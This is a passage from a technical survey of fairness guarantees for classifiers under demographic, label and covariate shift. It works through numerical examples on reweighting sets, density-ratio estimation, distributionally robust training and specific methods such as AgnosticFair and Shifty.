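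The second sum is zero if group $a$ makes up the same share of every source, because both groups are then spread over the sources in the same way. The overall difference is then an average of the differences within sources, so no mixture can have a larger gap than the worst source. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) reaches the same condition using information theory. It defines "redundant disparity" as the part of the disparity that a person's source accounts for, and proves that this part is zero when the protected attribute has the same distribution at every client. The second sum is also zero if the classifier accepts the same proportion of people in every source, however unevenly the groups are spread.

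For equalized odds to hold in a mixture, each group must make up the same share of the people with positive labels in every source, and likewise for negative labels. Equal overall group shares aren't enough. Suppose two sources are each half group $a$ and half group $b$, with true positive rates of 0.9 in source 1 and 0.5 in source 2 for both groups. In source 1, 80 percent of group $a$ and 20 percent of group $b$ have positive labels, and in source 2 these percentages are reversed. In an equal mixture, source 1 supplies 80 percent of group $a$'s positives but only 20 percent of group $b$'s, so the true positive rate is 0.82 for group $a$ and 0.58 for group $b$.

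Real data sources rarely meet such conditions exactly. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) bounds the unfairness of the combined population by the unfairness at the clients plus a measure of how different their data are. This bound might be low for hospitals in the same city, but probably not for banks in regions with very different racial make-ups.

A classifier can be fair on the combined data but unfair within individual sources, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Recent methods therefore constrain both. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) sets one equalized odds tolerance for the whole population and another for each client, such as a clinic. *LoGoFair* (2025) adjusts a trained model with a separate rule for each client, so that it can meet both kinds of constraint.

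Once there are three sources, a classifier that is fair at each source and on the combined data can still be unfair on other mixtures. Suppose three banks of equal size have 90, 10 and 50 percent of their applicants in group $a$, and a shared classifier accepts 80, 80 and 20 percent of applicants at the three banks, with no difference between groups at any of them. In the combined data, both groups have an acceptance rate of 60 percent. If the second bank leaves, the rate becomes 59 percent for group $a$ and 30 percent for the other group.

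Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Unified Group Fairness on Federated Learning*, use a larger mixture set, in which each component is one protected group at one client. The set therefore contains every mixture of clients and every mixture of groups. They include groups because a loan model that treats banks alike can still be much less accurate for some protected groups. They consider sets that reweight individuals freely too large to be practical, because training becomes too pessimistic.

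Zhang and colleagues measure fairness by how much accuracy differs between groups. For demographic parity, their set is very demanding. The adversary can take all of group $a$ from the source where it does best and all of group $b$ from the source where it does worst, so the largest gap in that direction is

$$\max_k r_k(a) - \min_k r_k(b)$$

In the two-source example this gap is 0.6. It has the same form as the worst gap under free point reweighting, with sources in place of people. Keeping it small means accepting nearly the same proportion of people from every source. A classifier can do that and still distinguish between people within a source, which it can't do if the gap must stay small under free point reweighting. But if one bank's applicants are much more likely to repay than another's, accepting nearly equal proportions from each will make the classifier less accurate.

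### Guarantees under demographic shift

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a method for cases where group shares will change. It assumes that the distribution of covariates and labels within each demographic group stays the same. The user supplies the group shares expected in the target, either as exact values or as intervals. As Barrainkua and colleagues describe it, Shifty trains a classifier on one part of the data and uses the other part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the classifier's unfairness in the target. If the bound is too high, Shifty returns no classifier.

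In their reproduction study, *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) motivate the method by saying that ordinary fairness guarantees fail when demographics shift. Guarantees of demographic parity and equalized odds can't fail this way if only the protected groups' shares change, so the bound then has to account only for sampling error.

Training for robustness to reweighting matters more when an attribute other than the protected one changes. For example, a lender may want equal acceptance rates for men and women while the age mix of its applicants changes. Older and younger applicants are then the two data sources. If nine tenths of the older applicants are men, nine tenths of the younger ones are women, and the classifier accepts more older people, a change in the age mix can open a gap between men and women. When the user gives an interval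 for the share of older applicants, checking only its two ends can miss the largest gap, which may lie between them.

Returning no classifier is a sensible option that most fairness methods lack, but it may happen often when groups are small. For example, the second part of the data might contain 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, with the classifier accepting about half of each. Even if the measured parity gap is zero, its 95 percent upper bound will be at least about 0.08, so no such classifier would pass with a tolerance of 0.05.

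### When label rates change within groups

The components of a mixture set can also be groups split by label, such as women who would repay and women who would default. Changing their shares produces the label shift that Asiaee and Aryan study. This shift preserves equalized odds but not demographic parity, and both results still hold if the groups' sizes also change.

The shift can also break predictive parity, which requires that an accepted person be equally likely to have a positive label in every group. That likelihood is

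$$P(y=1 \mid h=1, a) = \frac{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a}{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a}$$

The earlier medical test has true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A positive result is right 79 percent of the time when 30 percent of the group has the disease, and 90 percent of the time when half do. If the disease spreads in only one group, the same result will indicate a different probability of disease in each group.

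Demographic parity can be lost even if the share of positive labels changes by the same factor in both groups, contrary to a remark by Asiaee and Aryan. Suppose half of each group has a disease, and a test's true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.1 in group 0 but 0.7 and 0.3 in group 1. The share of positive results is 0.5 in both groups. If the disease becomes half as common in both, the share falls to 0.30 in group 0 and 0.40 in group 1. Their formal theorem gives the right condition, which also depends on how well the test works in each group.

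To restore parity, they propose a correction that needs no labels from the target. It estimates how common positive labels now are in each group, updates the predicted probabilities and chooses a new threshold for each group. The estimate can come from solving the acceptance-rate formula for $\pi_a$. If the test in group 0 now comes back positive for 50 percent of people, then $\pi_0 = (0.5-0.1)/(0.9-0.1) = 0.5$. Counting acceptances in each group is enough to measure the new parity gap, but the estimate helps keep the decisions accurate. It relies on the assumption that the distribution of features among people with the same label and group has not changed.

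Splitting groups by label also makes group DRO more useful for fairness. The error rate among women who would repay is 1 minus women's true positive rate, and the error rate among women who would default is their false positive rate. If no component has an error rate above 0.2, all true positive rates lie between 0.8 and 1 and all false positive rates between 0 and 0.2, so neither equalized odds gap can exceed 0.2. The worst component's error rate limits both gaps, so this protection is weak when that rate is high.

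### Uncertainty inside each group

All these mixture methods treat the components as fixed and known. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption by letting each group's distribution vary within a Wasserstein ball. In each round, their algorithm moves every record in the direction that increases its loss, with a penalty for moving it far. It then gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses on the moved records and updates the model.

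They tested it on the Adult data with six groups, formed by combining three racial categories with the two income labels. All education levels were equally common in the training data, while the test data had the natural mix of levels. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy in the worst group | Difference between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.92 |
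| Wasserstein ball, no groups | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Group DRO | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Konti and colleagues' method | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The new method's advantage over group DRO in the worst group was about as large as the variation between runs. The advantage was clearer when the proportion of highly educated people in the test data ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then around 0.40 to 0.45 and the new method's 0.60 to 0.63.

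Konti and colleagues measure accuracy rather than equalized odds, but because their groups include the label, their results also limit how large the equalized odds violations can be. The accuracy for high earners of one race is that race's true positive rate, and the accuracy for its low earners is one minus its false positive rate. The racial gaps in both rates therefore can't exceed the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. On average, the gaps were at most 0.19 for the new method and 0.26 for group DRO. For ordinary training the limit was 0.92, which is almost uninformative because most of that difference could be between high and low earners of the same race.

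The method worked about equally well for penalties of very different sizes, so it is easy to tune. But Konti and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty, unlike the radius of a ball, has no physical meaning, so a bank that trained a classifier this way wouldn't know how much the applicants within a group could change before the results stopped holding.

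## Whether a reweighting guarantee covers a change in covariates

A guarantee over mixtures of the protected groups never covers a change in a group's make-up, because every mixture weights all members of a group equally. A guarantee over weights on individual people can cover such a change, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### A shift inside one group

Half of each group in that population is in the upper stratum. Suppose that in the target only 20 percent of group 1 is, while group 0, the group sizes and the chance of a positive label in each stratum all stay the same. This is a within-group covariate shift. A thousand people now look like this:

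| Group | Stratum | People | With $y=1$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | upper | 250 | 200 | accept |
| 0 | lower | 250 | 50 | reject |
| 1 | upper | 100 | 80 | accept |
| 1 | lower | 400 | 80 | reject |

The classifier still accepts only the upper stratum. It accepts 100 of the 500 people in group 1, so that group's acceptance rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It accepts 80 of the 160 people in group 1 with a positive label, so the true positive rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Nothing changes in group 0, so the gaps between the groups in acceptance rate and true positive rate both rise from 0 to 0.3. The false positive rate in group 1 falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, which opens a gap of 0.14. Accuracy stays at 80 percent, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would not detect these changes.

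To turn the source records into this target, each person in group 1's upper stratum needs 0.4 times their original weight, and each person in its lower stratum needs 1.6 times. No mixture of the two groups produces these weights, so the parity gap is zero under every mixture but 0.3 in the target. Bounded reweighting includes the target only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.6.

A set that large also contains much worse populations, such as one where group 0's upper stratum grows to 80 percent while group 1's shrinks to 20 percent. The accurate rule's worst gap over the set is 0.6, twice its gap in this target. For a classifier that treats the two groups alike, keeping the worst gap at or below 0.1 limits accuracy to 55 percent. If the bank knew this shift was coming, the same kind of classifier could reach 60 percent accuracy.

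In their robustness test, Mandal and colleagues hold each group's total weight fixed. This may look like a restriction to mild cases, but for fairness gaps it excludes nothing that matters. The density ratio for a person with covariates $x$ in group $a$ is a product:

$$r(x,a) = \frac{P_T(a)}{P_S(a)} \times \frac{P_T(x \mid a)}{P_S(x \mid a)}$$

Everyone in a group shares the first factor, so it cancels out of the group's acceptance rate. If group 1 also shrinks to 10 percent of the population, its weights become 0.08 and 0.32, and group 0's become 1.8. Rescaling within each group restores the weights to 0.4, 1.6 and 1, so $\varepsilon = 0.6$ is still enough. The test therefore covers only changes within groups, which are the ones that can alter a fixed classifier's parity gap.

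### The transfer argument

Write $r_a(x)$ for the second factor in that product. The acceptance rate of group $a$ in the target is

$$P_T(h=1 \mid a) = \mathbb{E}_S[\,r_a(x)\,h \mid a\,]$$

which is a weighted acceptance rate in the source. If the weights $r_a$ belong to the set $\mathcal{W}$ that the classifier was trained for, then

$$\Delta_T(h) = \Delta^{r}(h) \leq \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \Delta^w(h) \leq \tau$$

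The argument is short and correct, but it needs four premises:

- Every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source.
- The density ratio within each group stays inside the bounds on the weights.
- A guarantee about the training sample also holds in the population behind it.
- The finished classifier actually reaches the promised fairness level.

The argument does not require $P(y \mid x,a)$ to stay the same. Acceptance rates don't involve labels, so a parity guarantee holds under any change in how likely people are to repay. For equalized odds, weights on whole examples can also represent changes in $P(y \mid x,a)$, as long as the joint density ratio of covariates and label stays within the bounds.

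The premise about kinds of people is the hardest to do without. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) studies how to estimate the average of an unknown function over a target population from its values on source data. Adil and Błasiok point out that this is impossible if the two populations have no kinds of people in common, even if both distributions are known exactly. A classifier still returns a decision for a kind of person absent from its training data, but no reweighting of the records constrains that decision.

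The premise is about the source population, not the training file. In a file with a hundred columns, hardly any future applicant matches a row exactly, even if the population has not changed.

### How far the density ratio can stray

Limits on the density ratio exclude some very mild shifts. Suppose a covariate follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both populations, centred at 0 in the source and at $\delta$ in the target. The ratio is

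$$r(x) = \exp\left(\frac{\delta x}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For positive $\delta$ it grows without limit as $x$ increases, so no bounded set contains the target, however small $\delta$ is. Yet, as noted earlier, the average of the ratio over the target is finite:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[r] = \mathbb{E}_S[r^2] = \exp\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Rezaei and colleagues probably confused an unbounded ratio with an infinite average. They cite *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010), which uses equal variances as an example where the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment.

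The second moment is infinite only when the source's standard deviation is at most 0.71 ($\sqrt{2}/2$) times the target's. *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2018) relies on the second moment being finite and notes that equal variances guarantee this. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, and the weighted classifier's error stayed close to 50 percent even with 5,000 training points. When the ratio was 0.75, learning succeeded fairly quickly. If the source is too narrow, a few extreme points receive enormous weights and determine which classifier is chosen.

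Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) give the example of two bell curves whose centres are 0.05 standard deviations apart. The weights have no upper bound, but this need not do much harm, because the largest weights occur only where a person is very improbable in both populations.

How much harm it does to a fairness guarantee can be worked out. Cut the ratio off at the bounds $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and hand the weight this removes to others in the group, or take back the weight it adds. The result is a permitted population. The group's acceptance rate in the real target differs from its rate there by at most

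$$\kappa = \max\big(\mathbb{E}_S[(r_a - 1 - \varepsilon)_+],\ \mathbb{E}_S[(1 - \varepsilon - r_a)_+]\big)$$

where the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. If only one group shifts, the gap in the target is at most $\tau + \kappa$. For the two bell curves:

| Shift in standard deviations | Average ratio over the target | $\kappa$ at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\kappa$ at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ |
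|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A guarantee at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ holds almost fully under a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is nearly useless under a shift of a full standard deviation, even though the average ratio is then only 2.7. Selective classifiers are affected most. For example, a rule that accepts the top 17 percent of the source accepts 51 percent of the shifted group, but reweighting with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ can raise its acceptance rate only to 27 percent.

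Small shifts in many covariates also add up. By a formula for Gaussians in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), the exponents of independent covariates add, so a shift of half a standard deviation gives an average ratio of 1.28 in one covariate and about 12 in ten independent covariates. A set of weights large enough for a shift in any single covariate can therefore be far too small when all of them shift.

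### From the sample to the population

Theorem 2 of Mandal and colleagues covers reweightings of the training examples, while a target is a reweighting of the source population. With free weights, the guarantee does not extend to the population, because the worst gap is then the highest score in one group minus the lowest in the other, and a sample can miss the population's extremes. Suppose a classifier rejects one person in a thousand in each group, all of them with some rare combination of features. A sample of 1,280 people has about a 28 percent chance of containing none of them. The worst gap on such a sample is 0, but in the population it is 1.

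A sample guarantee for free weights gives some protection against milder shifts. If a classifier accepts all 640 members of a group in a fresh sample, we can be 95 percent confident that it rejects at most about 0.5 percent of that group. If a shift makes no kind of person more than ten times as common, the rejection rate can rise to at most 5 percent. This reasoning doesn't work on the classifier's own training data, because a flexible learner could accept everyone in that data and treat everybody else differently.

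A guarantee against bounded weights generalizes much better. With group totals fixed, the worst gap depends only on each group's average score and the average distance of its scores from the median, and both can be estimated well from a moderate sample. For a yes-or-no classifier, it depends only on the two acceptance rates. Measuring robustness therefore takes little more data than measuring fairness. With 500 people from each group and a classifier that accepts about 40 percent of both, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.061 for the ordinary gap, 0.062 for the worst gap at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and 0.071 at $\varepsilon = 0.6$.

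This extends to classifiers chosen by training. Errors in the two acceptance rates can change the worst gap by at most $1+\varepsilon$ times their sum. Agarwal and colleagues' bounds for ordinary fairness limit those errors for every classifier in a class at once, if the class is not too complex. A population guarantee for bounded reweighting therefore follows from the ordinary one, with the error bound multiplied by $1+\varepsilon$, but no such derivation exists for free weights.

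### Checking the fairness level directly

The remaining premise is that the classifier is as fair as the theorem guarantees. The theorem allows a gap of $2\tau$ rather than $\tau$, and with the small penalties used in the experiments, its bound is too loose to exclude any gap. After training, however, the theorem isn't needed, because the same few averages, computed on held-out data, give the worst gap for any $\varepsilon$. For the accurate rule in the four-cell population, the worst gap is 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.6$, so a bank could have known before the shift that a gap of 0.3 was possible.

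### Why labels do not matter for demographic parity

Point reweighting allows a person's weight to depend on the label, which a covariate shift does not. One might expect the larger set to make the fairness constraint needlessly strict. For demographic parity it makes no difference. Take any weights $w(x,a,y)$ and replace each with the average over people who share the same covariates and group:

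$$\bar{w}(x,a) = \sum_y P_S(y \mid x,a)\, w(x,a,y)$$

The averaged weights stay within the same bounds and leave every group's total unchanged. Acceptance rates don't change either, because two people with the same $x$ and $a$ get the same decision. Weights on covariates can therefore produce any parity gap that label-dependent weights can. The worst gap is the same for both kinds of weights, whether the weights are free or bounded.

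This holds only if the group is one of the covariates. If the weights in the four-cell population can depend only on the stratum, the upper strata of both groups grow and shrink together, and the accurate rule's gap is zero under every such weighting. A method with these weights would not detect that the classifier has a gap of 0.3 when only one group shifts.

Averaging also explains why an unbounded density ratio can be harmless for a particular classifier. Parity depends only on the total weight of accepted people and of rejected people, so one can average the ratio over everyone in a group who gets the same decision. In the bell-curve example with a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, a classifier that accepts everyone above the source's centre accepts 50 percent of the source and 60 percent of the target. The average weight is 1.2 for accepted people and 0.8 for rejected people,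 so a reweighting with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives exactly the target's acceptance rate, even though some individual ratios are very large.

### Equalized odds is less simple

A guarantee over label-dependent weights still covers every covariate shift within the same bounds, since those shifts are a subset of the reweightings it allows. For equalized odds, however, the guarantee can be stricter than necessary.

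One factor is normalization. Suppose that only 20 percent of each group is in the upper stratum, with the usual chances of a positive label, so that the accurate rule has a true positive rate of 0.5 in both groups. Let $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and keep the group totals fixed. In one group, an adversary who sees the labels can multiply the weight of accepted positives by 1.2 and of rejected positives by 0.8, leaving negatives unchanged. This raises the group's true positive rate to 0.6. Doing the reverse in the other group lowers its rate to 0.4, which creates a gap of 0.2.

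An adversary whose weights depend only on stratum and group can produce only a smaller gap if each group's total weight must stay the same. Raising the small upper stratum's weight to 1.2 then lowers the large lower stratum's weight only to 0.95. The true positive rates reach 0.56 and 0.43, a gap of 0.13. If the group totals may change, this adversary can also use weights of 1.2 and 0.8 in one group and the reverse in the other, and the gap is 0.2 again. Robustness "at $\varepsilon = 0.2$" may therefore mean different things in two papers, depending on what each holds fixed.

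The other reason is that Mandal and colleagues average the true positive gap and the false positive gap. If the strata are equal again but the labels in group 1 are noisier, with 70 percent positives in the upper stratum and 30 percent in the lower, the accurate rule has a true positive rate of 0.8 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1, and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.3. To separate this effect from normalization, we drop the group totals and require only that no weight in a group be more than 1.5 times another in the same group.

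| Weights may depend on | Worst true positive gap | Worst false positive gap | Worst average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates, group and label | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covariates and group | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Both adversaries can widen either gap to 0.25. To widen both at once, the adversary must in group 0 give more weight to accepted people with positive labels and less to accepted people with negative labels, and do the opposite in group 1. Those people share covariates, so only weights that depend on the label can do this. When the ordinary gaps are zero, as in the original four-cell population, the two adversaries do equally well.

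### The price in the loss

The difference between the two kinds of weights is much larger for the loss. The accurate rule is wrong for 20 percent of the people in each of the four cells, so its error is 20 percent under any weights on stratum and group. If the adversary can also use labels to choose any fifth of the population, it chooses exactly the people the rule gets wrong. The error is then 100 percent, on a population that no covariate shift could produce.

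Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression on a single covariate. For 85 percent of people, $x$ is between 0 and 1 and the outcome is $x$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the other 15 percent, $x$ is between −1 and 0 and the outcome is exactly $|x|$. The model is a straight line through the origin, so it can't fit both groups. Ordinary training produces a slope of 1, with an average absolute error of 0.8 for the majority and 1 for the minority.

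Now let an adversary choose the worst 15 percent of the population for that line. If it selects by $x$ alone, it mostly picks members of the minority far from zero, and the average error is about 1.16. If it can also see outcomes, about three quarters of its picks are majority members with unusually large noise, and the error is about 1.90. Training against the second adversary directs attention to noise that no line can remove, instead of to the minority that a different slope would help. (Duchi and colleagues put the slope with the most even performance near zero. There the average errors are 0.5 and 0.92. They are equal, at about 0.82, for a slope of about 0.63.)

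Selecting by covariates alone has its own drawback, because it requires knowing the expected loss for each kind of person. With several labels for the same covariates, as when many people label the same image, one could average over the labels, and Duchi and colleagues show that the estimate then converges quickly. When each person has only one label, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, they assume that the expected loss varies smoothly with the covariates. Their bound on the excess loss then shrinks at best like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $d$ covariates. With ten covariates, halving that term takes about 2,000 times as much data. Their method did much better in experiments, and they suspect that the bound is too pessimistic.

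### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Training against an adversary whose weights can depend on labels can also fail to make a classifier more robust. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) studies training against all reweightings within a given divergence from the training data. It proves that when the loss counts mistakes and the worst-case error is below 1, the classifier with the lower worst-case error also has the lower ordinary error. The adversary increases the error by moving weight from correct decisions to mistakes, and the size of the increase depends only on how many mistakes there are. Minimizing the worst case therefore selects the same classifier as ordinary training.

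Under bounded reweighting, a classifier whose error $e$ is below one half has a worst-case error of $(1+\varepsilon)e$, so worst-case error also ranks such classifiers in the same order as $e$. But with free weights, every yes-or-no classifier that makes even one mistake has a worst-case error of 1, so worst-case error can't be used to tell good classifiers from terrible ones.

In practice, training minimizes a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, such as the logistic loss. For common substitutes, Hu and colleagues proved that robust training still has a solution that makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the training population. This result assumes unlimited data and a class that contains every possible classifier. With limited data and an ordinary class, they showed that any solution of robust training is also a stationary point, where training can stop,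 of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to outliers, so robust training can lower accuracy without making the decisions more robust. This may partly explain why accuracy on the Adult data still fell by about 8 percent when Mandal and colleagues removed their fairness constraint.

Returning the ordinary classifier is often the right answer under pure covariate shift, although Hu and colleagues call it too pessimistic. If $P(y \mid x,a)$ stays the same, the most accurate rule in every target is to accept everyone whose chance of a positive label exceeds one half, so a robust loss adds nothing when the class contains that rule. It can help when the class is too small to contain the rule, as with the straight line through the origin, or when $P(y \mid x,a)$ changes.

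Fairness is different, since even the most accurate rule can develop a fairness gap when the covariates shift. This is a good reason to separate the two parts of Mandal and colleagues' method. The fairness constraint would keep the bounded weights, because their dependence on labels is harmless there for parity. The loss would be an ordinary one or use weights that depend only on the covariates.

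Hu and colleagues trace the problem to weights that are not tied together across examples, and their remedy is to give everyone in a user-chosen category the same weight. On the Adult data, with the two income labels as the categories, the results were:

| Method | Ordinary error | Worst-case error over category shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Robust training, a weight for each example | 15.4% | 30.4% |
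| Robust training, a weight for each category | 18.7% | 19.1% |

Weighting individual examples did not help in this study, and it had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight data sets. Weighting categories improved robustness with a moderate trade-off, but only against the change the user had in mind. Such categories again form a mixture set, which does not cover changes within a category. If the categories are combinations of stratum and protected group, the set includes the shift in the four-cell population, but the user has to know in advance which strata matter.

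### Estimating the density ratio

The parity gap can be measured without the density ratio by counting acceptances in each group among unlabeled records from the target. The density ratio is useful for estimating true and false positive rates, which require labels that exist only in the source.

A common approach trains a classifier to tell source records from target records and converts its probabilities into ratios. Adil and Błasiok proved what they describe as the first full guarantee for doing this with logistic regression, when both populations come from the same exponential family, a broad class that includes bell curves. The number of records their bound requires grows with the eighth power of the desired precision, so halving the error takes 256 times as many. For bell curves that are close together, estimating each curve separately and dividing takes only four times as many. They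 also note that the standard guarantee for kernel mean matching, the most popular way to compute such weights, is no better than the one for a much simpler method, which learns the unknown function on the source and averages its predictions over the target. A lender using the simpler method would predict each new applicant's chance of repaying and average the predictions. Their theorems assume that the function's values are known without noise, but real repayment records are noisy.

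Unbounded ratios are harder to estimate. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, start with the ratio of the target to a blend of source and target,

$$\phi(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha\, r(x) + 1 - \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target's share of the blend. This can't exceed $1/\alpha$. With an even blend, a person who is twelve times as common in the target as in the source has a $\phi$ of about 1.85, and nobody can have more than 2. The method estimates $\phi$, cuts off the largest values and converts the result back into $r$. It requires a moment of the ratio slightly higher than the second to be finite, which two bell curves of equal width satisfy. For near-optimal predictions, Liu and colleagues also need the number of unlabeled records to grow as a power of the number of labeled ones. Their results concern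 regression, so a fairness guarantee would take further work.

The number of covariates is the bigger obstacle. Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, found the best possible rate when the ratio is smooth, even if the two densities are too irregular for anyone to estimate them separately. With $n$ records from each population, $d$ covariates and smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives the ratio has), the mean squared error at a given point shrinks like

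$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

For $\beta = 2$, halving the typical error takes 8 times as many records with two covariates and about 4,000 times as many with twenty. Mandal and colleagues used a version of the Adult data with 98 features and about 2,000 records.

The density ratio is even harder to estimate when the populations are far apart. *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) derives a lower bound on the error for a broad class of estimators. For squared error and other measures that penalize large errors heavily, the bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the populations. Estimates of the ratio are therefore least reliable for the large shifts that a fairness guarantee is most likely to miss. Merging the covariates into a few strata makes the ratio easy to estimate but hides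 any change inside a stratum. Such a change can still alter acceptance rates if the classifier accepts only some of the people in that stratum.

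## Methods designed for a change in covariates

Several methods from 2020 to 2023 are designed to keep a classifier fair when covariates shift, and they differ mainly in the information they require about the target. Some use no target data and train the classifier to withstand many possible reweightings. Others use unlabeled records from the target, and one requires a causal graph of what will change. Most of the methods make training harder with an adversary that maximizes the loss rather than unfairness.

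### Smooth weights

AgnosticFair, the federated method of Du and colleagues, needs no target data. Its adversary builds the weight of each training record from smooth bumps over the covariate space:

$$\theta(x) = \sum_m \alpha_m \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - b_m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha_m \leq B$$

The centres $b_m$ are training records, $\sigma$ is the width of the bumps, and the adversary chooses their heights $\alpha_m$. The training problem is

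$$\min_h \max_\alpha \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \theta(x_i)\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \theta(x_i) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ |C_\theta| \leq \tau$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on person $i$ and $C_\theta$ stands in for the parity gap:

$$C_\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)\,\theta(x_i)\,d_i$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the person's group, $\bar a$ is its average, and $d_i$ is the person's distance from the classifier's decision boundary, positive for people it accepts and negative for people it rejects.

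The two players take turns. With the weights fixed, each client improves the classifier on its own records, using a penalty on $C_\theta$ instead of the constraint. With the classifier fixed, the loss and the constraints are linear in the heights, so the server finds the worst heights with a linear program. The clients send the server only sums and coefficients, not their records.

The distance replaces the yes-or-no decision because gradient methods can't handle a count that jumps when someone crosses the boundary. It is an imperfect substitute because $C_\theta$ can be zero even when the groups' acceptance rates differ. Suppose half of group 0 is at distance 1 and half at −1, while a fifth of group 1 is at distance 4 and the rest at −1. Both groups have an average distance of 0, so under equal weights $C_\theta$ is zero, but the acceptance rates are 50 and 20 percent.

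Because $C_\theta$ subtracts the unweighted average $\bar a$, it also responds to changes in group sizes, which don't affect the parity gap. If a classifier accepts everyone at distance 1 and the weights raise group 1's share from 50 to 70 percent, $C_\theta$ is 0.2. The penalty, as printed, is a multiple of $(C_\theta - \tau)^2$, which is smallest when $C_\theta$ equals $\tau$, so training pulls the classifier towards a small advantage for group 1.

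The width of the bumps limits how differently the adversary can weight two similar people. The experiments used $\sigma = 1$. If gender is a single column coded 0 or 1, every bump gives a woman between 0.61 and 1.65 times the weight of a man whose other covariates are the same, so the ratio of their total weights stays within that range too. The earlier four-cell shift, in which only group 1 moves towards the lower stratum, needs ratios of 0.4 in the upper stratum and 1.6 in the lower. These differ by a factor of 4, but the bumps allow a factor of at most 2.7, so the set excludes this shift even if group sizes can also change. Narrower bumps would include it, along with many worse populations.

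### One weight for each cluster

The second of two algorithms in Du and Wu's *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) needs no target data. It sorts the training records into clusters and gives every record in a cluster the same weight. This assumes that people in the same cluster were equally likely to enter the training data, and that no cluster's chance of entering was far from the average. The adversary chooses a weight $r_k$ for each cluster to maximize the loss, while keeping the vector of weights within $\rho$ of a vector of ones. The limit on the covariance is the same as in AgnosticFair. The experiments used 300 clusters and $\rho = 0.4$. Du and Wu call the set of allowed weights a Wasserstein ball, but the formula only limits how far the weights are from 1 and doesn't involve any distance between people.

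The optimization problem as printed omits AgnosticFair's requirement that the weights average 1. If $\rho$ limits each cluster separately, the adversary can set every weight to 1.4, which multiplies the whole loss by 1.4 and leaves the best classifier unchanged. Only the fairness constraint could make the adversary choose other weights. The code presumably normalizes the weights, since the results differ from those of ordinary fair training.

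### Weights the adversary never tries

A more serious problem is that the fairness constraint restricts the adversary as well as the learner. In Du and Wu's algorithms, the linear program searches for the weights with the highest loss among those under which the current classifier is fair enough, so it excludes exactly the weights that would reveal unfairness. AgnosticFair has the same problem because the server's linear program includes the same constraint.

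The four-cell population shows the effect if the chance of a positive label in group 1's lower stratum is raised from 0.2 to 0.4. The rule that accepts only the upper stratum is then wrong for 40 percent of people in that cell and 20 percent in each of the others. Suppose the adversary can give each cell between 0.4 and 1.6 times its original weight, with group totals fixed. To maximize the loss, it shifts group 1's weight towards the lower stratum, which raises the overall error from 25 to 28 percent and lowers group 1's acceptance rate to 0.2. If group 0's weights don't change, the parity gap is 0.3.

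The constraint forbids that choice, but the rule's error in group 0 is the same in both strata, so the adversary can also move group 0 towards the lower stratum without lowering the overall error of 28 percent. Both acceptance rates are then 0.2, and the gap is zero. Because the rule is perfectly fair on this shifted population, the learner has no reason to change it, even though other permitted weights produce a gap of 0.6.

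The constraint can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If group 0's make-up could not change and the largest permitted gap were 0.05, the adversary could lower group 1's acceptance rate only to 0.45, and the worst error would appear to be 25.5 percent instead of 28 percent. A classifier that is unfair where its loss is high is therefore protected from the adversary.

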